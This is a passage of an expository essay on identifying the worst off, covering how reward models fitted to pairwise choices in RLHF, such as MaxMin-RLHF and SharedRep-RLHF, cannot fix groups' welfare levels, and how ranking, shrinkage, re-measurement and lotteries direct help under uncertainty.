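A developer that wants a chatbot to serve its worst-off users well needs a measure of how well each group fares. Usually the developer has only a record of which of two answers people chose. It can use these choices to train a reward model, a function that scores each answer by predicting how much a person or group will prefer it. Several research teams have proposed training language models to raise the predicted reward of the group for which it is lowest.

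A reward is a narrow proxy for welfare, since a destitute user may like the chatbot's answers more than a rich one does. It also has a more basic defect than the proxies for poverty or illness, because users' choices between answers contain no information about which group has lower welfare. The developer has to add that information and may do so without noticing.

### From choices to rewards

Most developers use some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour.

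The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answer $y$ has reward $r(y)$ and answer $y'$ has reward $r(y')$, the probability that an annotator picks $y$ is

$$\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Fitting the model finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If annotators pick one answer over another 73 times in 100, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is about 1.

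### Why choices do not fix levels

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change that group's predicted choices. But it can change which group has the lowest reward.

Suppose a chatbot can explain a disease in a plain, mixed or technical style, and its users are novices and experts. The table shows the novices' rewards and three versions of the experts' rewards.

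| Rewards | Plain | Mixed | Technical | Leximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 3 | 2 | 0 | |
| Experts, as first fitted | 0 | 1 | 3 | Mixed |
| Experts, plus 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Plain |
| Experts, minus 4 | −4 | −3 | −1 | Technical |

In all three versions, experts choose technical over mixed 88 per cent of the time and mixed over plain 73 per cent of the time. A developer could not determine which version is right from any number of choices, yet leximin selects a different style in each. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators never compare answers to different questions.

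Software always produces some constant, so the gap in the data is easy to miss. Many analyses assume that a reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the answer, with different weights for each group. Adding the same amount to one feature of every answer would leave the predicted choices unchanged, but it would shift each group's rewards by an amount that depends on the group's weight for that feature. The way an engineer centred the features could therefore change which group has the lowest reward.

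The size of the gaps is also hard to interpret. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in a survey called *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, include a factor $\eta$ for how consistently people choose, so that the probability of picking $y$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta(w(y) - w(y'))}},$$

where $w$ is the annotator's actual benefit from an answer. The choices reveal only $\eta$ multiplied by the difference in benefit. If two groups would each gain 1 point from the better answer, but one picks it 73 per cent of the time and the other 95 per cent, the fitted gaps will be 1 and 3.

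Disagreement within a group has the same effect as inconsistency. If half the members strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, the fitted gap is 0, as it would be if nobody cared. If everyone always picks the same answer, a larger gap always fits slightly better, so the fitted gap depends on when training stops or what limits the developer sets.

Without a further assumption, a developer cannot compare groups' gains either, or even estimate the sum of welfare. Suppose 40 per cent of people gain 3.7 points from one answer rather than another, and the other 60 per cent lose 1.5. With $\eta = 1$, annotators will pick the first answer half the time, just as they would if everyone were indifferent, although it gives people about 0.6 points more on average.

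### Training for the group with the lowest reward

Chakraborty and colleagues start by showing how a single reward model can fail a minority of users. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups, one preferring answers a primary-school pupil could follow and the other preferring answers only someone with a doctorate in the field could understand. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy rose to 72 per cent for the larger group and fell to 42 per cent for the smaller, which is worse than chance.

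Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, gives each group its own reward model. If the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, an algorithm alternates between fitting a reward model to each group's choices and moving each user to the group whose reward model best explains their choices. The developer then trains the language model in rounds, each time calculating every group's average reward under the current language model and adjusting it to raise the lowest average.

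This is maximin applied to groups. It doesn't take the second-lowest group into account, and because it uses averages, it cannot detect a badly served person in a well-served group.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80 per cent of simulated users preferred positive film reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 compared answers from trained models with those from the original model, Tulu2-7B.

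| Training method | Win rate, users wanting simple answers | Win rate, users wanting specialist answers |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, groups at ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The evaluation used 50 questions. If each win rate is based on 50 independent judgements, its standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the advantage over a single model trained on equal groups could be due to chance. The advantage for the smaller group in the last row is larger, and the other two pairs of simulated groups show the same pattern.

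The method depends on finding the lowest reward, but Chakraborty and colleagues don't describe normalising the groups' rewards to a common scale or argue that the fitted rewards are already comparable. In the film experiment, one group's reward tracks sentiment and the other's tracks length. Which reward is lower depends on constants that the choices don't determine. If one group's constant were low enough, every round would train for that group, making the method ordinary RLHF for its members alone.

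The experiments test this weakness only mildly. A film review can easily be both short and positive, so a model that alternates between the two aims can satisfy both. The danger is greater when what suits one group harms the other, as with the plain and technical explanations.

### Putting rewards on one scale

A developer can remove the arbitrary constants by adopting a convention, but each convention is an assumption about which people are equally well off.

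The weakest is a limit on how large rewards can be. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimate a reward model for each annotator and combine the models using a family of rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory. They assume that everyone's rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. This limits the statistical errors but doesn't determine the levels. For example, a limit of 10 would allow all three versions of the experts' rewards.

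Halpern and colleagues describe results on welfare that assume rewards between 0 and 1. If every group's best answer scored 1 and its worst scored 0, the zero-one rule would fix the reward levels, but Hausman considered that rule unfair. Under it, a group that finds every available answer nearly useless would have the same range of rewards as a group that finds them all excellent.

Even with rewards limited to this range, choices can be a poor guide to total welfare. The survey compares the average welfare of the best policy with that of the policy ordinary reward learning selects when nothing keeps it near the original model. In the worst case, the ratio of the first to the second grows at least in proportion to $\eta$ and at most in proportion to $\eta^2$. Consistent choices make the problem worse because people who always pick the better answer reveal nothing about how much better it is.

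Another convention is to measure rewards from a common starting point. When Park and colleagues train a separate model for each person, they subtract from each reward the average reward the person would get from a reference set of answers. Any constant added to all of a person's rewards appears in both quantities and cancels. Their method doesn't need to compare people, because each person has their own model.

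A developer who used the same subtraction to decide which group was worst off would be assuming that all groups are equally well off with the reference answers. If the reference answers come from the existing chatbot, a group that the chatbot has always served badly would be treated as starting at the same level as a group that it serves well. Leximin would then give priority to the group that had gained least, even if another group was still worse off.

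The scale of each group's estimated gains also affects the ranking. Suppose one new model gives novices a gain of 1 and experts a gain of 2, while another gives novices 2 and experts 1. Leximin ranks the two models equally. But if novices choose less consistently, so that their fitted gains are half as large, the estimates become 0.5 for novices and 2 for experts under the first model, and 1 for both groups under the second. Leximin then ranks the second model higher, because the estimates understate novices' gains.

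Park and colleagues also study feedback in which annotators divide a probability of 100 per cent among the possible answers according to how much they like each one. This conveys more than a single choice, but someone who loves two answers equally and someone who hates them equally will both report 50 and 50. The researchers add charges that make honest reporting each annotator's best strategy. This would discourage exaggeration, but even honest reports of this kind don't show how much an annotator likes the answers overall.

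### When the worst-served group is also small

Separate reward models also create a statistical problem. A small group supplies few choices, so its model is the least accurate, although it may matter most. To address this, *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) assumes that everyone's preferences draw on a few shared traits, such as a liking for correct answers, and that groups differ in how much weight they give each trait. The method learns the traits from all the data and the weights from each group's own choices.

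They tested it on film reviews, school mathematics problems and single-turn dialogue, in which a chatbot answers one message. The first two tasks used simulated groups and small models: GPT-2 for film reviews and a model with 1.5 billion parameters for mathematics. For film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave positive sentiment a weight of 70 per cent and brevity 30 per cent. For mathematics, the majority gave brevity a weight of 80 per cent and correctness 20 per cent. The minority also gave correctness 20 per cent, but wanted detailed, step-by-step reasoning instead of brevity.

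The table shows the minority's average score at each share of the data. With a max-min policy trained on the true scores instead of estimates, the minority scored 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

| Minority share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
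| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

When the minority supplied 1 per cent of the film data, sharing closed a little under half of the gap between MaxMin-RLHF and the policy trained on true scores. On mathematics, sharing helped greatly when the minority's share was small, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15 and 20 per cent. One explanation is that borrowing from the majority helps while the minority's own data are scarce but hurts once they are sufficient, because the two groups want opposite things from most of an answer.

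Chance may explain some of the pattern. MaxMin-RLHF did worse on mathematics when the minority's share was 5 per cent than when it was 1 per cent, even though more data about the minority should not have hurt its performance.

The simulation also makes scores comparable between groups, which real choices would not. Mukherjee and colleagues built each group's true score from normalised measures of length, sentiment or correctness, and so chose what it means for one group to score 0.6 and another 0.7. The reward models were trained only on which answer in each pair scored higher, so a difference of 0.01 produced the same label as a difference of 0.5. The experiments are therefore a useful test of whether a method learns what a minority prefers, but they don't test whether it can tell which group is worse off. The main results also give the minority's scores without the majority's.

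### How many choices it takes to find the lowest group

Even if reward levels are comparable, an agent can tell which of two groups has the lower reward only if the errors in its estimates are smaller than the gap between the groups. Random errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of choices, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as much data.

Mukherjee and colleagues derive a larger number of choices that is sufficient to bring the lowest group's reward, after deducting the penalty for drift, within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number has two parts. One grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, as in ordinary RLHF. The other, which they call the price of the max-min objective, grows roughly in proportion to $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the worst-off group and the next. Halving $\Delta$ multiplies this second part by about 16, and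 reducing $\Delta$ to a tenth multiplies it by about 10,000.

The fourth power comes from the method of proof. The errors in the rewards shrink with the square root of the number of choices, but the proof then bounds a second quantity by the square root of those errors, so the guarantee improves only with the fourth root of the number of choices. That step could use a tighter bound, because the divergence in it shrinks with the square of the errors when they are small. This would reduce the requirement to about $1/\Delta^2$.

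An agent may not need to tell two close groups apart. As with the panels that Henzinger and colleagues studied, errors of at most $\delta$ lower the reward of the worst-off position by at most $2\delta$, even if the agent picks the wrong group as worst off. Telling the groups apart matters when the agent must act on which one is worst off, for example by sending that group's members extra help. It matters much less when the agent only has to choose a policy under which nobody's reward is very low.

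### Lowest reward and highest entropy

The theorem measures the distance between groups by entropy, which is a measure of how evenly a probability distribution is spread. For each group $u$, Mukherjee and colleagues consider the policy that a developer would get by training for that group alone. For a single prompt, it gives answer $y$ the probability

$$\nu_u(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r_u(y)/\beta}}{Z_u},$$

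where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from it, and $Z_u$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Their Lemma 4.1 states that the group with the lowest reward under the max-min policy is the one whose $\nu_u$ has the highest entropy.

This cannot be true in general. Adding 10 to all of a group's rewards multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so $\nu_u$ and its entropy don't change. But the group's reward rises by 10, which can move it out of last place.

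Suppose there are two possible answers, which the original model gives equally often, and $\beta$ is 1. One group assigns them rewards of 0 and 3, and the other assigns both a reward of 5. The first group has the lower reward whatever the chatbot does. Its entropy is about 0.19, while the second group is indifferent and so has the highest possible entropy, about 0.69. The lemma therefore picks the second group as the worst off. If we subtract 10 from the second group's rewards, that becomes the correct choice, although neither group's preferences have changed.

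The proof goes wrong in two places. For any policy $\pi$, a group's average reward minus the drift penalty equals

$$\beta \log Z_u - \beta D(\pi \,\|\, \nu_u),$$

where $D$ measures how far $\pi$ is from the group's ideal policy. The first term is the most the group could get from a model trained only for it, and the second is what it loses through compromise. The proof drops the first term as though it were the same for every group, but it differs between groups, and it contains the added constant.

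A later step replaces an average over the compromise policy's answers with an average over the answers the group's ideal policy would give. The two averages are guaranteed to be equal only if the two policies are the same. So even if a developer normalised the rewards to make the first term equal for everyone, the lowest group would be the one whose ideal policy was furthest from the compromise, which need not be the one with the highest entropy.

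The experiments don't depend on the lemma, because the algorithm looks for the lowest estimated reward directly, but the theorem does, because its $\Delta$ is a difference in entropy. The theorem gives the number of choices needed to find the group whose ideal answers are most evenly spread. That may be a group whose members choose inconsistently or disagree with one another, because this makes the gaps between fitted rewards small, and small gaps produce an even spread when the original model's answers are evenly spread too.

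### Groups that look worst off because data are scarce

Researchers who train a model on a fixed set of choices often use pessimistic estimates. They score a policy by the lowest reward compatible with the data, rather than the most likely reward, so that training doesn't favor answers that seem good only because nobody has tested them.

This pessimism is sensible for one group, but it can mislead an agent that compares several. When each group has its own reward model, the range of rewards compatible with a group's data is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of choices it supplied. Suppose the majority supplied 9,900 choices, the minority supplied 100, and both have a true average reward of 2. If pessimism lowers the majority's estimate by 0.05, it lowers the minority's by about 0.5. The agent compares 1.95 with 1.5 and concludes that the minority is worse off,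 although the difference comes only from having less data about them.

A developer might welcome this as a precaution, since a group that supplied few choices may well be badly served. But it combines two ideas that Rawls kept separate: giving priority to the worst off and assuming the worst. If two groups were equally content, the one that had answered fewer questions would get priority.

Subtracting a reference level changes the effect of pessimism without removing it. In the version that Park and colleagues use for individuals, a policy identical to the reference scores zero under every compatible reward, so pessimism doesn't lower its score. Uncertainty grows as the policy moves away from the reference. If an agent compared groups this way, the group with the least data would tend to appear to gain least from any change.

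Mukherjee and colleagues' algorithm avoids the problem by subtracting the same penalty from every group. The penalty depends on the policy and the size of the whole dataset, so it cannot change which group ranks lowest under a given policy. They justify this with another lemma, which states that sharing traits makes the error in every group's rewards shrink as the total number of choices grows.

That is too strong. If the minority supplied only one choice, any number of majority choices could reveal the shared traits but not how much weight the minority gives to each. The proof treats each group's error on its own data as if it were the error on everyone's data. Park and colleagues, who also assume shared traits, reach a more plausible bound with two parts. One shrinks as the pooled data grow, and the other shrinks only as the person supplies more choices of their own. Sharing still helps,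 because each person's data have to determine only a few weights. But a poorly sampled group remains more uncertain than the rest, and a pessimistic estimate that reflects this uncertainty would push it towards last place again.

### What other questions could add

Recent work suggests asking each annotator for more than one choice. Halpern and colleagues report that, even under quite restrictive models, one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split between two strong and opposite preferences. An egalitarian rule would treat these populations differently. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences are distributed. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can provide similar information, and the time someone takes to choose may show how strongly they feel.

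According to the survey, knowing that distribution makes it possible to optimise any measure of social welfare. For leximin, this is true only if the model already has a convention for setting people's welfare levels. Predicted choices depend only on differences between a person's rewards, so adding a constant to all of them has no effect, whether the person makes one comparison, two comparisons or a choice among three answers. Response times may show that Ana cares more than Ben about which answer she gets, but not that she is worse off than him regardless of the answer. Richer choice data mostly improve comparisons of people's gains, which a utilitarian needs.

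Pooling everyone's choices doesn't avoid the difficulty. Halpern and colleagues explain that a sufficiently flexible Bradley–Terry model fitted to a whole population ranks answers as the Borda voting rule does, by the probability that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable, and an answer can rank highly even if a small group finds it useless. Real models are less flexible, and can even rank one answer above another when every annotator prefers the second.

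A developer that wants to learn about levels has to ask about them directly. It could have people rate how useful an answer was on a scale with described points, or ask them how their lives are going. It could also have a language model predict a person's life satisfaction from what they have written. These predictions would at least use one scale for everybody, and researchers could check them against surveys.

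But agreement with a survey would show only that the model predicts survey answers. If Dora says 8 and Emil says 5 because they use the scale differently, a model that predicts both answers perfectly will reproduce the difference. A model that predicts imperfectly will tend to place unusual people near the average for others who write as they do, much as a proxy means test placed Ana among her neighbours in brick houses. A fair test would therefore have to check not only the average error but also whether the model identifies the people with the lowest answers, and whether people in different groups who get the same prediction give the same answer.

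## Ways to direct help when the worst off are uncertain

Better questions and fairer tests reduce the errors in welfare estimates, but an agent usually has to help someone before it knows who is worst off. It can correct its estimates, collect more data, or share the help among several people. Without errors, most of these remedies would give the same results as leximin, but averaging welfare over a worst-off group would not, so it changes the agent's goal as well as its method.

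### What "worst off" means under uncertainty

Suppose an agent can help one of three people. A's welfare is certain to be 30. B's welfare has a 60 per cent chance of being 28 and is otherwise 90. C's welfare has a 20 per cent chance of being 0 and is otherwise 80. B's welfare is independent of C's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected level | 30 | 52.8 | 64 |
| Chance of being worst off | 32% | 48% | 20% |
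| Expected shortfall below 35 | 5 | 4.2 | 7 |
| Expected rank, with 1 as the worst off | 1.8 | 1.92 | 2.28 |

C is worst off whenever C is at 0. Otherwise, B is worst off if B is at 28, and A is worst off if B is at 90. The expected shortfall is how far a person's possible level falls below 35, multiplied by the chance of that level, so C's is 0.2 × 35, or 7.

A therefore has the lowest expected level, B is the most likely to be worst off, and C has the largest expected shortfall. If the agent knew everyone's true level, the same person would rank worst on all these measures.

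Leximin gives priority to whoever is actually worst off, so the agent is most likely to help the right person by choosing B. But when B is at 28, a grant worth 10 points can raise the lowest level by only 2, because A is at 30. On average, the grant raises the lowest level by 3.2 points if it goes to A, 2 if it goes to C and 0.96 if it goes to B. If the grant is worth only 2 points, giving it to B also raises the lowest level the most on average.

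Some of these measures depend on how far apart welfare levels are, not only on their order. If C's bad outcome were −200 instead of 0, C would have the lowest expected level, at 24, but everyone's chance of being worst off would be unchanged. The expected shortfall also depends on where the agent draws the line. If the line is anywhere above 37.5, A has the largest expected shortfall.

### Choosing what to rank by

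Statisticians who rank schools and hospitals face the same choice. Laird and Louis (1989), in *Empirical Bayes Ranking Methods*, proposed ranking by expected rank. An item's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other item ranks ahead of it. They applied the method to exam results from 18 British secondary schools, estimating how well each would serve a pupil who scored low on a verbal reasoning test.

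For pupils with low verbal reasoning scores, School 17 came first on the raw estimates, far ahead of the rest. But it had no pupils with scores that low, so its estimate was extrapolated and had a very large margin of error. Its expected rank was 11.3, with a standard deviation of more than five places. School 12 came last on every method, but its expected rank was 16.7 rather than 18. School 12 came second for pupils with a higher score, so which school serves a pupil worst depends on the pupil's score.

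Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006) explain in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* that the right ranking depends on which mistakes matter most. Ranking people by expected rank works best for getting the whole order roughly right. To find the worst fifth, an agent should rank people by their chance of being in it. Likewise, an agent with two grants to give among A, B and C would compare their chances of being among the two worst off, which are 88, 60 and 52 per cent.

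Lin and colleagues tested these methods on death rates at 3,173 American dialysis centres. The method for finding the fifth with the highest death rates flagged 635 centres, and expected ranks flagged all but 39 of these. With one year of data, every method would misclassify about 20 per cent of all centres, including about half of the worst fifth. Improving the data would have helped far more than choosing a better target.

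The choice of ranking method matters more when some estimates are much noisier than others. In simulations where the noise variance differed by up to a factor of 100, ranking by raw estimates produced about 23 per cent more squared error than using expected ranks.

The researchers chose not to study an all-or-nothing target, which counts any misclassification as complete failure, partly because many answers score almost equally well on it. Finding the one worst-off person is similarly all-or-nothing, so an agent following leximin should expect to fail often, whichever target it picks.

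### Shrinking the estimates

Shrinkage replaces each estimate with its posterior mean, which is closer to the group average when the estimate is less reliable. If an estimate has no noise, shrinkage leaves it unchanged, so this method gives the same result as leximin when the data are perfect.

Shrinkage disadvantages people about whom the agent knows little. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) uses the example of radon, a radioactive gas, in American homes. Officials had tested between 1 and 261 homes in each of 274 counties. Gelman and Price built a model with the same sample sizes in which a county's true radon level was unrelated to its location or the number of homes tested. When they highlighted the counties with the highest raw averages, counties with fewer than about six measurements appeared far too often. Counties with so few measurements appeared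 far too rarely when the estimates were shrunk.

The same thing happens with welfare. In the earlier population of 1,000 people, 900 have good records, with noise of 5, and 100 have patchy records, with noise of 20. The agent can help 20 people.

| How the agent chooses | Number with patchy records | Average true level of those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest raw estimates | 12 | 35.7 |
| Lowest shrunken estimates | 0 | 28.7 |
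| Most unusually low estimates for records of that quality | 2 | 29.4 |
| Perfect knowledge | 2 | 25.8 |

Shrinkage picks people who are much worse off than those picked using the raw estimates, but it almost never picks anyone with patchy records, although two of the 20 worst-off people have them. The method in the third row, which Gelman and Price also describe, divides each estimate's distance from the average by the spread expected for records of that quality. This gives people with patchy records their share of places, but the two it picks have an average level of about 39 because the agent has little evidence about who in that group is worst off.

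An agent can also consider how likely each person is to be very badly off, as well as their expected level. Suppose two people have the same shrunken estimate, an expected level of 39, but one has patchy records and the other has good records. The person with patchy records has a 9 per cent chance of being below 27, and the other has a 0.4 per cent chance. Someone looking for extreme hardship should investigate the person with patchy records.

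Shrinkage can make the choice between options worse if the agent is wrong about how welfare varies. In the village of 100, the uneven plan leaves one person at 45 and everyone else at 80, while the even plan leaves everyone at 50. If the agent knows the average and spread under each plan but assumes a normal distribution, it raises a forecast of 45 under the uneven plan to about 76, and so prefers that plan by a still wider margin. If it knew that one person in 100 would be at 45, it would raise the same forecast only to about 51, which is much closer to the truth but still just above the 50 that everyone has under the even plan.

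### Helping a worst-off group

Rawls compared the prospects of "representative individuals" and did not expect anyone to find the single worst-off person. Both of his suggested definitions of the least advantaged cover large groups. Averaging over a group cancels much of the noise in individual estimates, and an agent can often identify who is in the group more reliably than who is poorest within it.

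In *Are the world's poorest being left behind?*, Ravallion (2016) uses a similar idea to estimate the "consumption floor", the lowest level at which anyone in a population normally lives. He argues that the lowest figure in a household survey is a poor estimate of the floor, because it may reflect a mistake or an unusually bad week. He instead averages over people with low recorded consumption, giving more weight to those who are more likely to be the poorest.

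His formula assumes that this likelihood falls in a straight line as recorded consumption rises, reaching zero at a cutoff $y^*$. A person who consumes $y_i$, below the cutoff, then has the weight

$$\phi_i = \frac{y^* - y_i}{\sum_j (y^* - y_j)},$$

where the sum covers everyone below $y^*$. The weight is the person's share of the total shortfall. Multiplying each person's consumption by their weight and adding up gives

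$$\text{floor} = y^*\left(1 - \frac{SPG}{PG}\right).$$

Here $PG$, the poverty gap index, is the average shortfall as a share of $y^*$, counting people above the cutoff as zero. $SPG$ is the average of the squared shares. Both are standard poverty measures, so researchers can estimate the floor from published statistics.

In the public lecture *Global Inequality*, Ravallion (2015) gives an example in which six people consume $0.50, $0.50, $1.00, $1.25, $2.50 and $5.00 a day and the cutoff is $1.25. The three people below the cutoff have shortfalls of $0.75, $0.75 and $0.25, so their weights are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, and the estimated floor is $0.57. If the person at $1.00 moves up to $1.25, only the two people at $0.50 remain below the cutoff, and the estimate falls to $0.50.

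Someone has gained and nobody has lost, so leximin ranks the new situation higher. An agent that tried to maximise Ravallion's floor would oppose the change, so the formula is a questionable goal, even if it is a useful estimate.

It also departs from leximin when the data are perfect, because its weights are assumed rather than based on the size of the errors. If one person consumes $0.25 and 99 others consume $1.00, the estimated floor is $0.97, so the destitute person hardly affects it even if the agent is certain of what that person consumes.

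Ravallion estimated that the floor in the developing world averaged $0.67 a day from 1981 to 2011, at 2005 prices, with a standard error of $0.10. Lowering the cutoff from $1.25 to $1.00 reduced the estimate to $0.55. The floor rose by only about 0.4 per cent a year, although the share of people in extreme poverty fell sharply.

Ravallion (2018) updated the estimates using a poverty line of $1.90 at 2011 prices and put the floor at about $1.00 in 2015, up from $0.87 in 1981. Extending past trends in a straight line, he calculated that the poverty rate would reach zero by 2025 but the floor would not reach $1.90 until 2278. Extreme poverty did not end by 2025, and a projection over more than 250 years deserves even less trust. The formula may also account for some of the slow rise, because when people just below the cutoff escape poverty, it shifts their weight to the poorer people who remain,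 as in the six-person example.

The estimate has still drawn attention to whether help reaches the very poorest. *Lifting the floor?* (Margitic and Ravallion, 2019) found that social insurance, mainly public pensions, raised the floor the most in developing countries. Social assistance, mainly targeted cash transfers, raised it by only 1.5 cents. *Social Protection and Economic Development* (Ravallion, Jolliffe and Margitic) reports that the floor in the United States had been falling for 30 years and that food stamps made up for only part of the decline.

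### Measuring again before acting

An agent can also use its first estimates to draw up a shortlist, then measure the people on it again. Suppose it has interviewed 1,000 people whose true levels have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the noise in each interview is also 10. It has one grant, and it interviews the 20 lowest scorers a second time. The expected level of each person is then

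$$\frac{50 + \text{first estimate} + \text{second estimate}}{3}.$$

Here are the results for three of the 20.

| | First estimate | Expected level after one interview | Second estimate | Expected level after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco | 4 | 27 | 31 | 28 |
| Nadia | 12 | 31 | 13 | 25 |
| Omar | 19 | 34.5 | 30 | 33 |

Marco had the lowest score of all 1,000 people, and the agent would have given him the grant after one interview. After a second interview, it gives the grant to Nadia, assuming nobody else on the shortlist has an expected level below 25. In a population like this, the second interview changes who gets the grant about two-thirds of the time.

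If the 20 lowest scorers are interviewed again, the true well-being of the person who gets the grant averages about 24, instead of about 27. Interviewing all 1,000 people again would lower that average only slightly more, to about 23.5, so the shortlist provides most of the benefit with 2 per cent of the interviews. But more than a third of the time, the worst-off person is not among the 20 lowest scorers, and further work on the shortlist cannot find them.

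More data also helped modestly in the dialysis study. With one year of data, some centres ranked in the worst tenth had only a 45 per cent chance of truly being in the worst fifth. Lin and colleagues report that four years of data raised this to 57 per cent.

A second interview is not worth the delay if people on the shortlist could come to serious harm while they wait, if it is likely to repeat the error in the first, or if no plausible result would change the decision.

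Money spent on interviews could often help people directly. Suppose the agent has €1,000, each interview costs €40 and each grant is €200. It can interview the 20 people again and pay for one grant, or give grants to the five lowest scorers now. The five grants reach the worst-off person about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth for the single grant after the interviews.

A government may face a similar choice between screening more people and improving the predictions it uses to select them. In Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' model, a program whose predictions account for a quarter of the variation in outcomes finds about 44 per cent of the worst-off fifth by screening the fifth with the lowest predictions. Screening two-fifths would raise this to about 69 per cent. Improving the predictions to account for 45 per cent of the variation, while still screening one-fifth, would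 raise it to about 54 per cent.

In this case, the extra screening is worth more than twice as much as the better predictions, so the government should choose it unless it costs more than twice as much. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues find that improving predictions tends to be the better investment only when existing predictions explain almost none or almost all of the variation. They assume that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm.

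### Acting only on clear comparisons

A more cautious agent could give one person priority over another only when their estimates differ by more than error would likely produce. With noise of 10 in each estimate, the usual 95 per cent standard requires a difference of about 28 points. In the population of 1,000, about 100 people have first estimates within 28 points of Marco's, so the agent could not say that he was worse off than any of them.

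Laird and Louis found the same pattern on a small scale. For pupils with low verbal reasoning scores, they described the schools as forming essentially three groups, and they could not tell the schools within each group apart. The bottom group contained four schools. An inspector could reasonably visit all four, but would have little reason from the data to single one out.

As the errors shrink, so does the required difference, and with perfect data the agent would follow leximin. Until then, it needs another way to choose when the comparison is unclear. If it makes no change, it favours the existing situation, and the agent's uncertainty harms anyone whom that situation treats badly.

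This standard also disadvantages people with poor data. Someone whose estimate has noise of 20 would need to score about 40 points lower than someone whose estimate has noise of 5 before the agent could call them clearly worse off. The agent can avoid this by using the standard only to rule out anyone who is clearly better off than someone else, and treating everyone left as a candidate. People with patchy records then stay on the list because the agent cannot rule them out, but the list may be long.

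### Spreading help among the candidates

If several people might be worst off, the agent can divide the help among them. Suppose one person is at 10 and another is at 14, the agent cannot tell which is which, and it has 10 points of help to give. If it gives everything to one person, the lowest level will be 14 if it guesses right and 10 if it guesses wrong, for an average of 12. If it gives each person 5 points, the lowest level will certainly be 15.

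Dividing the help between two people raises the lowest level more, on average, than giving it all to one of them whenever the gap between them is smaller than the total amount of help. If the gap is larger, the two approaches do equally well on average, but dividing the help guarantees that the worse-off person gets some of it. Small gaps are the hardest for an agent to judge, so dividing the help tends to work best when the agent is least sure who is worse off.

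But some kinds of help lose their value when divided. Half a course of antibiotics may cure nobody, and a city cannot give a tenth of a flat to each of ten homeless people. Sharing one grant among the 100 people whose estimates are close to Marco's would give each of them almost nothing.

An agent can use a lottery to allocate help that can't be divided. Gelman and Price suggest a similar method for maps. They randomly draw a complete set of possible true values for the counties, according to its probability given the data, and highlight the highest values. They repeat this to make several maps, rather than showing one best estimate for each county. An agent could make one such draw and help the person who is worst off in that draw. In the first example, A would have a 32 per cent chance of getting the grant, B 48 per cent and C 20 per cent.

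If the quality of people's records is unrelated to how well off they are, this lottery doesn't favour or penalise anyone for having poor data. Among the 1,000 people with good or patchy records, those with patchy records would get an average of two of the 20 places, the same as if everyone's true level were known. But the people chosen would be better off on average, with a true level of about 32, compared with 28.7 for those chosen using shrunken estimates. In the three-person example, the lottery would pick the worst-off person only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent if the agent always chose B.

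Leximin itself doesn't justify that loss, because it places no value on having had a chance of help. A defense of the lottery has to rest on fairness between people with similar claims. As the agent learns more, however, one person's chance of winning the lottery rises, and with perfect information the winner is always the person leximin ranks first for help.

### Assuming the worst about each person

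An agent might instead judge each person by their lowest possible level. In the three-person example, it would help C, who might be at 0, however small the chance of that. Even if the chance were one in a billion, and C were almost certainly at 80, the agent would help C rather than A, who is certainly at 30.

This rule assumes the worst about everyone. Because the data can rarely rule out every disaster, it gives priority to whoever might be suffering the worst one, however unlikely that is. The rule agrees with leximin when there is no uncertainty. When there is, it adds maximin, the rule for choice under uncertainty that Rawls distinguished from his principle of fairness. John Harsanyi doubted that people who didn't know their own place in society would choose maximin over the highest average utility unless, as Ravallion puts it, they were extremely averse to risk. An agent that follows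 this rule acts as if it were that averse to risk, even if its designers only wanted it to help the worst off.

Normally distributed errors have no limit, so the agent must decide how unlikely a possibility it will consider, and that decision can change the ranking. The next table compares the lowest scorer with good records, whose expected level is 21, and the lowest scorer with patchy records, whose expected level is 39. For each probability, the table shows the level that each person has that chance of being below.

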